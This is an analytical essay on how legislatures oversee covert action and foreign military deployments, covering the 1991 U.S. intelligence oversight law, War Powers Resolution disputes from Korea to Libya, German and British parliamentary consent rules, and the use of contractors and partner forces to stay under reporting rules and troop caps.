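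This objection to the wording was reasonable, because an early conversation about what an ally might be willing to do is different from an instruction to do it. But the committees' chairmen had written to Bush the day before that they didn't intend to cover preliminary contacts about whether a foreign government was willing or able to help, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991). A clause excluding such contacts might have saved the rest of the provision. Bush also wrote that his intelligence services would not ask third parties to do what an executive order forbade the services to do themselves, but a president can change an executive order without Congress.

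Bush also objected to the negotiators' explanatory statement, which said that "timely" notice now meant notice within a few days, without exception. He considered this an unconstitutional limit on his office. He also rejected provisions that required committees to approve certain actions, on the basis of *INS v. Chadha*.

The House at first removed the part on oversight from its replacement bill, but the Senate kept a revised version. The two chambers agreed on a compromise, which the House passed by 419 votes to 4 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Bush signed it on 14 August 1991.

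### What the 1991 law requires

The main provisions are now in section 3093 of Title 50. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets out that section and a related ban on spending. Most of the main provisions are responses to events in the Iran-Contra affair.

| What happened in 1985 and 1986 | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first missile shipments orally, if he approved them at all | A finding must be in writing. If there is no time, officials must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours |
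| Reagan signed a finding for a shipment that had already taken place | Apart from those emergencies, a finding can't authorise anything that has already happened |
| National Security Council staff ran the Contra supply operation | Covert action by any department, agency or entity needs a finding, which must name each one with a significant role |
| Foreign governments and private companies provided money and aircraft | The finding must state whether a third party will pay for the action, take a significant part in it or carry it out for the United States |
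| North's group spent profits from the missile sales on the Contras | No agency may spend any funds available to it on covert action without a finding |
| Sales meant to free hostages also became a source of money for a war | The president must give notice of significant changes to an approved action |

A finding also can't authorise a violation of the Constitution or any statute, so a president could not use one to override a ban like Boland's. The executive already had to notify the committees of any secret transfer of a weapon worth more than $1 million. To prevent officials from avoiding this rule by splitting up transfers, the new law extended it to groups of items that the executive expects to exceed that total within a year, such as 12 items worth $100,000 each. But the duty depends on what officials expect, so a series of small transfers that nobody planned as a whole could still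 go unreported.

The third-party clause is weaker than the sentence Bush had vetoed. Under the 1990 bill, a request to a third party would itself have required a finding. Under the 1991 law, the president needs a finding only for a covert action "of the United States Government", and the clause sets part of what that finding must contain. The finding must name the American agencies involved, but it need only state whether a third party will take part, without naming it.

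If an ally sabotaged a factory at the president's request, the sabotage could count as an American activity under the 1991 law even if no American agency helped. The 1990 bill had defined covert action as activities "conducted by an element of" the government, but the 1991 law dropped those words. The law also has a clause that mentions third parties who undertake covert action on behalf of the United States, which supports this reading. However, Bush (1991) wrote on signing the law that he was pleased it no longer suggested that a request could be covert action. A later administration could cite his statement to argue that it need not report the request. Even so, the third-party clause gives Congress information about outside help that a war powers report need not contain, and a rule on AI contractors could copy it.

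Congress still depends on the president to decide when it is notified and how widely. The law requires a report before the action starts, but it keeps the exception for later notice "in a timely fashion". Bush's promise to give notice within a few days did not bind his successors, and the text does not clearly rule out another ten-month delay. The committees cannot approve or reject an action even when they are told in advance.

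The president can still limit notice of a covert action to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that in 2009 a House committee tried to let the intelligence committees decide when to restrict notice, but the White House threatened a veto and the House eventually accepted milder changes from the Senate. Since 2010 the president has had to tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and give them a general description. After 180 days he must either show those members the finding or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing to withhold it. He can renew those reasons every 180 days without limit.

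### Traditional military activities

The 1991 law was the first statute to define covert action. It covers activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends to hide its role. The definition excludes several kinds of work, including operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Agencies must still keep the committees informed about those, but the president doesn't have to make a finding. The exclusion that matters most for the armed forces covers "traditional" military activities, a term the statute doesn't define, and routine support for them.

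In 1990 the negotiators had tried to explain which activities would be exempt from needing a finding. Work by military personnel under a military commander would qualify if it took place during or immediately before an operation that the government meant to acknowledge. For example, soldiers who secretly disabled a coastal radar the night before an open invasion would need no finding, even if the government never admitted the sabotage. CIA officers who did the same job outside the commander's control would need one, unless their work was only routine support.

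After the veto, the Senate committee revised its explanation to satisfy the administration. The new version also covered activities before anticipated hostilities, provided that the president or the defence secretary had approved operational planning for those hostilities. This test is much looser, because armed forces may plan years in advance for a war that never happens. The open operation that was supposed to make the secret one "traditional" might therefore never take place.

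Bush went further when he signed the law, calling the definition of covert action unnecessary. He wrote that the historic missions of the armed forces included influencing "foreign capabilities and intentions", which is close to the statute's description of covert action. If a later administration adopted this view, it could give the military a task that would need a finding if the CIA did it, and treat it as ordinary military work.

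The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* warns that the line between military special operations and covert action is not always clear, and that Congress and the executive may disagree about which reporting rules apply. If the executive treats an operation as military, the intelligence committees may never receive a finding to dispute. In 2018 Congress expressly classed secret military operations in cyberspace as military activity rather than covert action.

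## Operations under the United Nations and NATO, 1990 to 2015

Governments often send troops abroad under a United Nations Security Council mandate or NATO command. Officials have used these arrangements to make three claims about why their own legislature need not approve a deployment. The mandate claim is that approval by an international body replaces approval at home. The command claim is that an operation commanded by such a body belongs to that body and not to the states that supply the troops. The size claim is that the state's own part is too small for the approval rule to cover.

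Officials tend to make these claims together, but each is about a different part of a rule. The mandate claim is about who can give approval, the command claim is about who is acting, and the size claim is about the threshold, so a law can address one without addressing the others.

### Korea and the Gulf

Congress anticipated the mandate claim in 1945. The UN Charter provided for agreements under which states would hold troops ready for the Security Council. Under the United Nations Participation Act, the president could negotiate such an agreement, but Congress had to approve it by law. He could then supply the promised troops whenever the Council called for them, without asking Congress again. The Act gave him no authority to supply any others. No state has concluded such an agreement, so no president has used the procedure.

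In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and the UN Security Council recommended that members help the South. President Truman sent aircraft, ships and then ground troops without asking Congress, and more than 36,000 Americans died in the war. The State Department argued that the president could act on his own constitutional powers, partly because an effective United Nations was "a paramount United States interest". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, still relied on that phrase in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011).

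The argument is weaker than the mandate claim. It treats the Council's vote as a reason for the president to use a power he already has, not as the source of that power, so the vote doesn't help him if he lacks the power.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council authorised states to use force to free Kuwait from Iraq. President George H. W. Bush maintained that he didn't need Congress's approval, but he asked for its support anyway, and Congress authorised him to use force "pursuant to" the Council's resolution. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2011) preserves this wording. In the four operations below, presidents went ahead without Congress's authorisation.

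### What section 8 covers

In section 8 of the War Powers Resolution, the U.S. Congress had rejected the claim that a UN or NATO mandate could authorise the United States to enter hostilities. The section bars anyone from inferring that authority from a treaty, whatever its date, unless Congress has also passed a law that specifically authorises the use of force and states that it is meant as authorisation under the Resolution. The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty are treaties, and Congress has passed no such law for either. Section 8 sets the same test for ordinary statutes, including spending laws, because a court had treated money for the Vietnam War as approval of the war.

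Section 8(c) counters much of the command claim. It defines the "introduction" of American forces to include assigning their members to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign forces that are fighting or about to fight. So an American pilot who joins an allied squadron in combat still counts as introduced by the president. Section 8(b) makes an exception for Americans who work in the headquarters of high-level allied commands set up before November 1973. The exception covers staff at NATO's main headquarters, but not pilots or infantry, because they don't work in headquarters.

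Section 8 has two gaps. It disclaims any intention to alter the president's constitutional authority, so a president who relies on that authority can say he is not inferring it from a treaty. It also does not address the size of an operation.

The executive branch has undermined the command claim. Under President Clinton's 1994 directive, a president may lend a foreign commander "operational control" of American troops, the power to direct particular tasks, but never gives up command. Congress later considered a bill to deny money for placing troops under UN control. The Justice Department's 1996 opinion, *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations*, objected that this would unconstitutionally limit the president as commander in chief, even with a provision for waiving the ban. The executive branch can't easily argue both that lending troops to the UN is a protected exercise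 of presidential command and that the resulting operation isn't the president's.

### Haiti and Bosnia

In July 1994 the Security Council authorised a multinational force to remove Haiti's military rulers and restore its elected president. Clinton prepared to send up to 20,000 troops without asking Congress to approve. At the last moment the rulers agreed to leave, and the troops landed without a fight. Eight days later the Office of Legal Counsel (1994) wrote that the deployment had satisfied the War Powers Resolution and was not a "war" in the constitutional sense.

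The Office judged whether an operation was a war by its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration", including the risk of casualties. It also argued that the Resolution's requirements to report within 48 hours and withdraw within 60 days make sense only if presidents may start operations alone. The Resolution disclaims granting any new authority, but the Office answered that it presupposes an authority that already exists.

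The claim was about the operation's size relative to a full-scale war, regardless of how much the allies were contributing. An operation of 20,000 soldiers could pass the test if nobody expected much fighting. The Office applied the test itself, using the executive's own forecast of the fighting.

The American commitment in Bosnia grew in stages. From 1993, American aircraft helped NATO enforce a UN ban on military flights. During a two-week bombing campaign in 1995, they made more than 2,300 flights. Clinton reported these operations to Congress and cited his own constitutional powers. After the warring parties reached a peace agreement, he planned to send about 20,000 ground troops to help NATO enforce it.

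The Office of Legal Counsel approved this too, in *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995). It conceded that ground troops were a "more problematic" kind of intervention because they face more danger and are harder to withdraw, but it thought the risks too low to make the deployment a war. One of the national interests it identified was completing a "pattern of inter-allied cooperation and assistance" that the earlier air operations had established, although Congress had never specifically authorised those operations either. On this reasoning, each operation that a president undertakes with allies strengthens the case for the next one.

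Congress came close to resisting the deployment to Bosnia. The House voted 294 to 125 to restrict money for any deployment there that Congress had not approved in advance. According to a House member's complaint in the Congressional Record (1995), negotiators weakened the restriction to a non-binding provision and then dropped it. In December the House rejected an outright ban on funding by 218 votes to 210, and the deployment went ahead.

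### Kosovo and the power to pay

NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia aimed to stop the repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council never authorised it, so the United States could not claim a UN mandate. A claim that US involvement was small would also have been weak, since the United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft in a campaign of more than 14,000 strike sorties. The bombing began on 24 March and ended on 10 June, about two weeks after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit.

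Four House votes on 28 April left the president's position unclear. The House rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2 and an order to withdraw by 290 to 139. It voted 249 to 180 to bar money for ground troops unless Congress approved them. A resolution authorising the air campaign failed on a tie, 213 to 213.

Clinton had meanwhile asked for about $6 billion, most of it for the campaign. Congress provided the money, and he signed the spending law on 21 May, four days before the 60-day limit expired. That month, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law amounted to authorisation. It published its reasoning after the war in *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000).

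"Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo" had to address section 8 because the spending law didn't mention the War Powers Resolution. It argues that one Congress can't bind the next, so a 1973 statute can't dictate the words a later Congress uses to authorise a war, as long as that Congress's intent is clear. On this view, section 8 survives only as a "background principle" for interpreting unclear laws.

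The lawyers then argued that the spending law was clear. Defense Secretary William Cohen had told a House committee that the money would pay for the campaign until the end of September if necessary. The law required a report on further deployments planned up to the same date. It also defined the operation as lasting until "such date as NATO may designate", which they took as evidence that Congress expected the bombing to continue past the deadline.

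The principle is sound, since an ordinary statute can't stop a later Congress from changing its mind. The evidence that it did so here is less convincing, because the House had refused to authorise the same campaign three weeks earlier. A federal appeals court had also warned in 1973 that a vote to supply troops already fighting in Vietnam didn't prove consent to the war. The Office answered that Congress could have paid only for a withdrawal, as it had done for Somalia in 1993. But the 60-day limit was supposed to spare Congress from having to do that, and under the Office's reading Congress must explicitly refuse to let the troops fight while keeping them supplied.

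Thirty-one members of the House sued. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they lacked standing because Congress still had political means of stopping the campaign. It could have forbidden the use of American forces, cut off the money or impeached the president. But Clinton could have vetoed a law forbidding the campaign, and removing him would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

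The government never had to defend the legality of the bombing. It argued in the appeals court only that the case should not be heard, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* did the same when the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, which it declined to do. Judge Laurence Silberman thought that nobody could bring such a suit, because judges had no workable standard for "hostilities". Judge David Tatel disagreed in his concurrence in *Campbell v. Clinton* and wrote that the court could have decided the question for a plaintiff with standing.

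### Libya

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise force to protect Libyan civilians. American strikes began on 19 March, and President Obama reported them to Congress two days later.

The Office of Legal Counsel justified the use of force by citing two national interests, regional stability and the credibility of the Security Council. Obama had said that if nobody enforced the Council's demands, they would be "little more than empty words". Glennon (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Words*, described this as an argument that a Council resolution expands the president's power. In a footnote, however, the Office accepted that American law doesn't require such a resolution before the president acts. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the United States has a vote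 and a veto on the Council. A president can therefore help to pass a resolution and then cite the Council's credibility as a reason to use force. Louis Fisher, a scholar of war powers, told the Senate that only Congress can authorise force abroad, according to Common Dreams' *War Powers Expert Disputes Obama Administration Justification for Libya Military Action* (2011).

By early April the United States had handed the operation over to NATO and moved to what the administration called a supporting role. The 60-day limit expired on 20 May without authorisation from Congress, and American forces kept flying. On 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, defended this to the Senate. In his testimony, Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because it was limited in four ways:

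1. **Mission.** American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians, which the Security Council had authorised.
2. **Exposure.** No American had been killed or wounded, and American forces were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
3. **Escalation.** There were no American ground troops and little chance of a wider war.
4. **Means.** The United States mostly provided intelligence and refuelling. Its strikes were confined to air defences and to limited attacks by armed drones.

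Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four limits had been missing, so his argument is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. But the executive decides whether each limit is present, and none of them appears in the Resolution.

He accepted that NATO forces as a whole were fighting more intensely than the Americans among them, but argued that the 60-day limit applies only to American forces. In his argument, the handover mattered because it reduced the American share of the fighting, not because NATO's command turned American strikes into someone else's. This was a new kind of claim about size, because it compared the American part in the war with the allies' part.

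The American share was still considerable. Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011) reports that Koh told the senators American forces had flown a quarter of all sorties. Paust's *Constitutionality of U.S. Participation in the United Nations-Authorized War in Libya* cites news reports of scores of American strikes after the handover. Koh also testified that American help was "critical to the success of the mission". He was urging Congress to support the operation and wanted to show what would be lost without it, but his testimony damages his legal argument, because a contribution can look minor when measured in sorties and still be essential to the campaign.

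Critics also pointed to section 8(c), because Americans were coordinating and accompanying allied forces in combat. Koh replied that the provision creates a duty to notify Congress but not to withdraw. Otherwise, he argued, assigning one American soldier to help a foreign army could start the 60-day period. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh had arguably defeated the section 8(c) argument, but found the rest of his case on "hostilities" less persuasive.

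Koh's example is a fair warning about how broadly 8(c) could apply, but his reading of the text is open to doubt. The reporting section applies when forces "are introduced" into any of three situations, the first of which is hostilities. An assignment to a foreign army in combat would naturally count as an introduction into hostilities. The exception in 8(b) also suggests this, because it provides that headquarters staff need no further "specific statutory authorization". That exception would be odd if assignments to allied forces could never require more than a notice. Even on Koh's reading, a president must tell Congress about such assignments.

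Some government lawyers also disagreed. The emptywheel blog post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* relays a report by the journalist Charlie Savage that Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon. Senator Bob Corker told Koh that his argument was "narrow" and "cute". On 24 June the House acted as it had over Kosovo. It refused to authorise the operation, by 295 votes to 123, but also refused to restrict the money for it, by 238 to 180. The NATO operation lasted until the end of October, and a court dismissed another suit by members of Congress for lack of standing.

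### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the same claims. In the early 1990s German soldiers served on NATO radar aircraft over Bosnia, on ships enforcing an embargo in the Adriatic and with a UN force in Somalia. Parties in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, challenged these missions.

In July 1994 the court ruled that the constitution lets Germany join military operations run by organisations such as the UN and NATO. The government must still get the Bundestag's consent to each armed deployment, normally in advance and by simple majority. In an emergency it may send troops first, but it must then promptly ask for consent and bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. The mandate claim therefore failed completely, since membership of an alliance did not remove the need for consent.

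The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out the procedure for the Bundestag to approve deployments. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, planned duration and expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. Under a simplified procedure for small, low-risk deployments, the government circulates the request, and consent follows automatically after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members ask for a full debate.

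A case about NATO's AWACS aircraft, which are unarmed radar planes with multinational crews, tested the command claim. In early 2003 they patrolled Turkish airspace before and during the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq. The German government didn't ask the Bundestag for approval, because it regarded the flights as routine surveillance of an ally's airspace. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, took the government to court.

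In May 2008 the court ruled that the flights had needed consent. Consent is required when the particular circumstances create a concrete expectation, not just a theoretical possibility, that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. There must be factual signs, for example in the mission's purpose and the troops' orders, that the mission could lead to the use of force, and that use of force must be close at hand. Soldiers can be involved without firing weapons themselves. The crews over Turkey were watching for an Iraqi attack, and their radar data could have guided the allied response.

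The court also explained why the alliance setting made consent more important. A parliament approves a treaty once, in general terms, and governments then develop the alliance among themselves for decades. If a decision inside NATO could commit German soldiers to a conflict, the Bundestag would lose its say without having voted to give it up. The judges also held that courts can fully review the government's forecast of the risk. In American practice, by contrast, the executive relies on its own prediction. The German court's reasoning would also apply to an alliance's AI system that German soldiers helped to operate.

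The ruling could not affect the flights, because the court had refused to stop them in March 2003 and issued its final decision five years after they ended. Requiring parliamentary consent also gives allies that depend on a shared unit reason to worry, because one member's parliament could remove part of the crew at the start of a war. In 2011, Germany abstained in the Security Council vote on Libya and withdrew its crews from AWACS aircraft over the Mediterranean.

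In 2014 the Bundestag set up a commission on this problem, led by the former defence minister Volker Rühe. Its 2015 report recommended keeping the requirement of prior consent. It proposed that the government report annually on the shared military capabilities for which allies depend on Germany, so that members would know the effect of refusing consent. It also proposed that the law state that work in permanent allied headquarters normally needs no consent, an exception much like section 8(b). A bill based on the report never passed.

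### British pilots in other countries' squadrons

In Britain, the convention that the Commons votes before military action grew out of its 2003 vote on Iraq, and no statute requires such a vote. In August 2013 the Commons rejected a government motion on military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272. A year later it approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, in a motion that promised a separate vote before any British strikes in Syria.

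In July 2015 the campaign group Reprieve published documents showing that British pilots had already taken part in strikes over Syria while serving in allied units as embedded personnel. Defence Secretary Michael Fallon answered that embedded personnel operate as if they belonged to the host country's forces, under its chain of command, and remain subject to British law. The government could add that the 2013 vote had concerned President Assad's use of chemical weapons and not the Islamic State group, but that doesn't account for the 2014 promise of a separate vote.

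This argument relied on the command claim alone, and it succeeded. The Commons approved British strikes in Syria in December 2015. The following April, Fallon announced that the convention doesn't apply to embedded personnel, and the government offered Parliament yearly figures on them instead. No court could test his position, because the convention isn't law. If the pilots had been American, section 8(c) would have treated their assignment as an introduction of forces, and the President would have had to report to Congress even under Koh's reading.

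### Law and enforcement

The mandate claim has the weakest legal support. Section 8 and the German court both rejected it, and American government lawyers avoided relying on it by treating UN resolutions as evidence of a national interest. The command claim failed wherever a binding rule dealt with it, but worked in Britain because the rule there was only a convention, which the government could interpret for itself.

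The size claim is harder to dismiss, because most legislatures would accept some threshold. Germany's is whether its forces are expected to become involved in armed conflict. Arguably, a short, low-risk deployment is not a "war" under the American constitution. But nothing in the War Powers Resolution supports measuring American hostilities against what the allies are doing. That argument worked in 2011 because Congress would neither approve the operation nor stop paying for it, and no court would rule on it.

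German law differs from American law most in who can sue. A group in the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to protect parliament's rights, even when the majority supports the government. In the United States, 31 members of the House sued over a 78-day bombing campaign but could not get a ruling on whether it had broken a 60-day limit.

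## Contractors and partner forces, 1999 to 2021

Every reporting trigger in the War Powers Resolution refers to "United States Armed Forces". A pilot who works for a private company isn't a member of them, so a president can send him into a foreign war without reporting to Congress or starting the 60-day clock. Section 8(c) extends to Americans serving in allied units, but only if they are members of the armed forces, so it doesn't cover him either. Nor would the Resolution cover an AI company's engineers if they ran an agent for the army.

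In 1973, Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed an amendment to close the gap. It would have treated anyone who worked for the government, including under contract, as a member of the armed forces if that person was fighting abroad or advising foreign troops who were fighting. The Senate rejected it, which makes it hard to argue that the Resolution covers contractors anyway.

### The personnel caps in Colombia

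In 2000 Congress approved $1.3 billion for Colombia and its neighbours to support Plan Colombia, the Colombian government's campaign against the drug trade. Guerrillas and paramilitary groups protected the coca crop, and some members of Congress feared that the United States would be drawn into Colombia's civil war as it had been into Vietnam's. Section 3204 of the funding law, *106th Congress Public Law 246*, therefore barred spending on more than 500 American military personnel or 300 contractors in support of the plan. The president could exceed either cap if Congress passed a joint resolution. He could also waive the caps once, for up to 90 days, if American forces were in hostilities or about to enter them.

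Unlike the War Powers Resolution, this law counted contractors, but it counted a contractor only if that person was a "United States individual civilian". The president had to report every 60 days on contractors' numbers, locations and activities, but the report also covered only these civilians.

By August 2001 more than 400 civilians were working for contractors under the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Pilots Hired to Boost U.S. Drug War* (2001). The largest firm, DynCorp, employed 335 people, fewer than a third of them American, and other firms employed 60 to 80 Americans. The cap of 300 applied only to Americans, so fewer than 200 people counted towards it. The State Department had told DynCorp to hire as many as 50 pilots from Guatemala, Peru, Colombia and other countries. Their job was to fly Colombian soldiers into the coca-growing areas, one of the programme's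 most dangerous tasks.

Representative Jan Schakowsky said most members had understood the cap to cover 300 people of any nationality. An aide to Senator Patrick Leahy thought Congress should have been told about the foreign staff but conceded that the department might be within the law. The text of the cap supports the department, so using foreign staff avoided the rule without breaking it.

By 2003 Congress had capped American troops and contractors in Colombia at 400 each. *Andean Counterdrug Initiative (ACI) and Related Funding Programs* (Veillette, 2005) reports that there were between 247 and 400 contractors that year and between 208 and 396 military personnel. In a January 2004 memo to the defence secretary, *Legislation to Extend U.S. Personnel Cap in Colombia*, O'Connell (2004) wrote that the government's needs were "pushing the limits" and proposed caps of 800 troops and 600 contractors.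 Congress approved those caps that October.

The caps did force the administration to go back to Congress for more people. But the new contractor cap still left out foreigners, three years after the press reported the gap. Congress could have added them when it changed the numbers, which weakens any complaint that the State Department tricked it.

### Troop ceilings in Afghanistan and Iraq

Presidents sometimes set troop ceilings that no statute requires. The Obama administration limited American forces to 8,448 in Afghanistan from January 2017 and to 5,262 in Iraq, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Force Management Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan; Readiness and Strategic Considerations* (2017). These ceilings didn't cover contractors.

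Peters (2021) collected the numbers for both groups in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*. The table gives the Afghanistan numbers and the ratios calculated from them.

| Quarter | American troops | Pentagon contractors | American citizens among the contractors | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2011 | 99,800 | 90,339 | 20,413 | 0.9 |
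| July to September 2012 | 76,500 | 109,564 | 31,814 | 1.4 |
| July to September 2014 | 27,800 | 45,349 | 17,477 | 1.6 |
| January to March 2017 | 8,400 | 24,900 | 9,522 | 3.0 |

The ratio of contractors to troops more than tripled, but the number of contractors fell by over 70 per cent. Bases need guards, cooks and mechanics after many troops have left, so the ratio could have risen even if nobody had replaced soldiers with contractors to stay under a troop ceiling. General John Nicholson, the commander in Afghanistan, nevertheless told the Senate in February 2017 that the Pentagon had to "substitute contractors for soldiers in order to meet the force manning levels". Peters considers it difficult to judge from the ratio whether Nicholson was right.

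Army helicopter units are a clearer case. The Army sent aircrews to Afghanistan but left many of their mechanics at home and paid contractors to maintain the aircraft. Jim Dubik, a retired general, told the House committee that a brigade's aircraft needed 400 to 500 civilian mechanics at about $100 million a year. He got the estimate from friends in army aviation and warned against treating it as exact. Representative Jim Cooper called the practice "fudging on the cap". Carter Ham, another retired general, said he didn't believe troop ceilings were meant simply to swap soldiers for contractors, according to Stars and Stripes' *Lawmakers question Iraq and Afghanistan troop caps, use of contractors*.

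Until August 2017, the Pentagon also left troops on short missions and temporary duty out of its reported totals for Afghanistan. The reported number rose from 8,300 in the quarter before the change to 11,100 in the quarter of the change. Late that year the Pentagon stopped publishing troop numbers for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, but it kept publishing contractor numbers every quarter.

### Blackwater and the CIA

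In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, cancelled a secret programme to find and kill al-Qaeda terrorists and told the congressional intelligence committees about it the next day. According to CBS News' *CIA Hired Outsiders to Help Hit Al Qaeda*, one earlier director had cancelled the programme, another had restarted it, and it had never become fully operational. In 2004 the agency had hired Blackwater, a private security company, to help. ABA Journal's *CIA Hired Blackwater to Help the Agency Find and Kill Terrorists* reports that the CIA spent several million dollars without finding or killing anyone. It was unclear whether the CIA had wanted Blackwater's staff to do the killing or only to assist.

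Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said that Congress should have been told about the programme before it began. In Democracy Now!'s *CIA Had Secret Assassination Plan*, she also said Panetta had been told that Vice President Dick Cheney had ordered that it be kept from Congress. In an interview quoted in emptywheel's *Bill Leonard* (2009), Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, agreed that the CIA should have told the committees but thought that the law might not have required it. He called it "a judgment call". *Bill Leonard* argues that it was a judgment call only because Congress had left the executive such a large loophole.

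Under the 1991 rules, covert action by any American agency needs a finding even if a contractor does the work, so hiring a company didn't take the programme outside the law. But the finding need not mention the contractor, because the clause on third parties excludes the government's own contractors. It was less clear whether the programme had gone far enough to require notice. The CIA must tell the committees about significant activities that it anticipates, but the law doesn't define when an idea becomes an anticipated activity. President Bush had also signed a finding in September 2001 that authorised lethal operations against al-Qaeda. A defender could therefore argue that the programme was one way of carrying out an action that Congress already knew about. The need for notice would then depend on whether the programme was a "significant change" to that action.

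The Christian Science Monitor's *Reports* gives evidence for both sides. The novelist Joseph Finder had written that the programme was little more than "a PowerPoint presentation and a task force". But a former official told the Washington Post that the Blackwater phase involved "lots of time spent training". If so, the CIA had gone well beyond discussing an idea, and preparing a private company for such work seems significant. CBS News reported that the company's involvement was a major reason for Panetta's emergency briefing. The House Intelligence Committee opened an investigation into whether the CIA had broken the law by keeping silent.

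### Paying partner forces

Troop ceilings also encouraged commanders to rely on other countries' soldiers. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016) lists greater use of partner forces among the ways the Pentagon worked within the ceilings, alongside airpower, special operations forces and contractors.

Section 127e of Title 10 of the U.S. Code is one source of money for partner forces. Congress enacted it in December 2016 to replace a temporary authority from 2004. It lets the defence secretary spend up to $100 million a year on foreign forces, irregular groups or individuals who support American special operations against terrorism. The American ambassador in the country concerned must agree, and the secretary can't delegate the decision to release the money.

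Suppose American special forces pay a Somali unit to help them against a militant group. If American soldiers accompany the unit into a fight or coordinate it from a base, section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution treats their assignment as an introduction of American forces. If they only pay and equip the unit, its raids create no duty to report under the Resolution. Section 127e fills part of this gap because funding the unit triggers its reporting duty, even if no American goes near the fighting.

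The secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing 15 days before the support starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary can give notice up to 48 hours after releasing the money. The secretary must send a new notice if the scope changes, or if the funding changes by $1 million or 20 per cent, whichever is less. Each notice must identify the recipients and describe the support, its cost and expected duration, the American operation and the legal authority for it. The secretary must also send reports twice a year and, when any support ends, explain why within 48 hours.

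Congress has strengthened these duties several times. Since 2021, an amendment has also required the notice to identify whom the partner is fighting and whether an authorisation for the use of military force covers that enemy. Many war powers reports are vaguer about the president's legal basis. The same amendment made clear that section 127e doesn't authorise bringing American forces into hostilities, including in the ways that section 8(c) describes.

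The committees still have no vote on the support, and the secretary doesn't have to notify them of each raid. The twice-yearly reports must summarise the partner's significant activities, but the list of required contents doesn't mention casualties. The foreign affairs committees, which handle war powers in both chambers, don't receive the reports.

### Limits on contracting out

Federal procurement rules forbid agencies to hire contractors for "inherently governmental functions", meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that officials must do it themselves. Commanding troops and directing intelligence operations are standard examples, and White House guidance from 2011 also lists combat. Contractors may still do much of the work that supports combat, including transport, repairs, training and many guard duties.

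The Blackwater programme was a borderline case. A press report reproduced in Copswiki's *Blackwater Disclosure Adds to CIA Worries* describes the company as having "management and training responsibility" for it. Training is ordinary contract work, but managing a programme to kill people looks much more like directing an intelligence operation. The agency that wants the contract makes the first judgment in such cases, and the rule doesn't require it to tell Congress its decision.

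Contracts also create records, though outsiders can't always read them. ICIJ's *Outsourcing War* describes an attempt to find the contract of MPRI, an American military consulting firm, for work in Colombia. The contract was missing from both the Pentagon's response to a freedom of information request and the federal contracts database. The firm and two departments refused to release it for "proprietary" reasons. Congress had approved MPRI's hiring, so the secrecy limited what the public knew more than it hid the contract's existence from legislators.

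Congress can require the executive to count contractors. In 2008 it told the Pentagon, the State Department and the American aid agency to keep common databases of their contracts and contractor staff in Iraq and Afghanistan. Early data were unreliable, but the Pentagon's quarterly census eventually covered foreigners as well as Americans. Peters reports 22,562 contractors in Afghanistan in late 2020, including 1,813 armed guards. Only 7,856 of the contractors were American, so a cap worded like the one in Colombia would have excluded nearly two-thirds of the total.

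### Cost, skill and motive

Governments had reasons unrelated to Congress for hiring contractors. DynCorp's director in Colombia told the Los Angeles Times that the United States lacked enough qualified people and that the Latin American pilots spoke fluent Spanish. In April 2001, poor Spanish among contract workers contributed to an accident in which Peru's military shot down a plane carrying American missionaries, killing a woman and her baby daughter. Brian Sheridan, the Pentagon official who oversaw MPRI's work, told Congress that in theory the military could do everything the firm did. He called the decision to use it "a manpower issue", as quoted in CorpWatch's *Colombia*.

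The same article quotes Myles Frechette, a former ambassador to Colombia, who found it "very handy" to use an outfit outside the armed forces because nobody wanted to see American soldiers killed. Embassy officials said that hiring foreign pilots reduced the risk of an American being shot down. These remarks are evidence that officials wanted to avoid the political damage from American deaths, which isn't quite the same as wanting to avoid a report to Congress.

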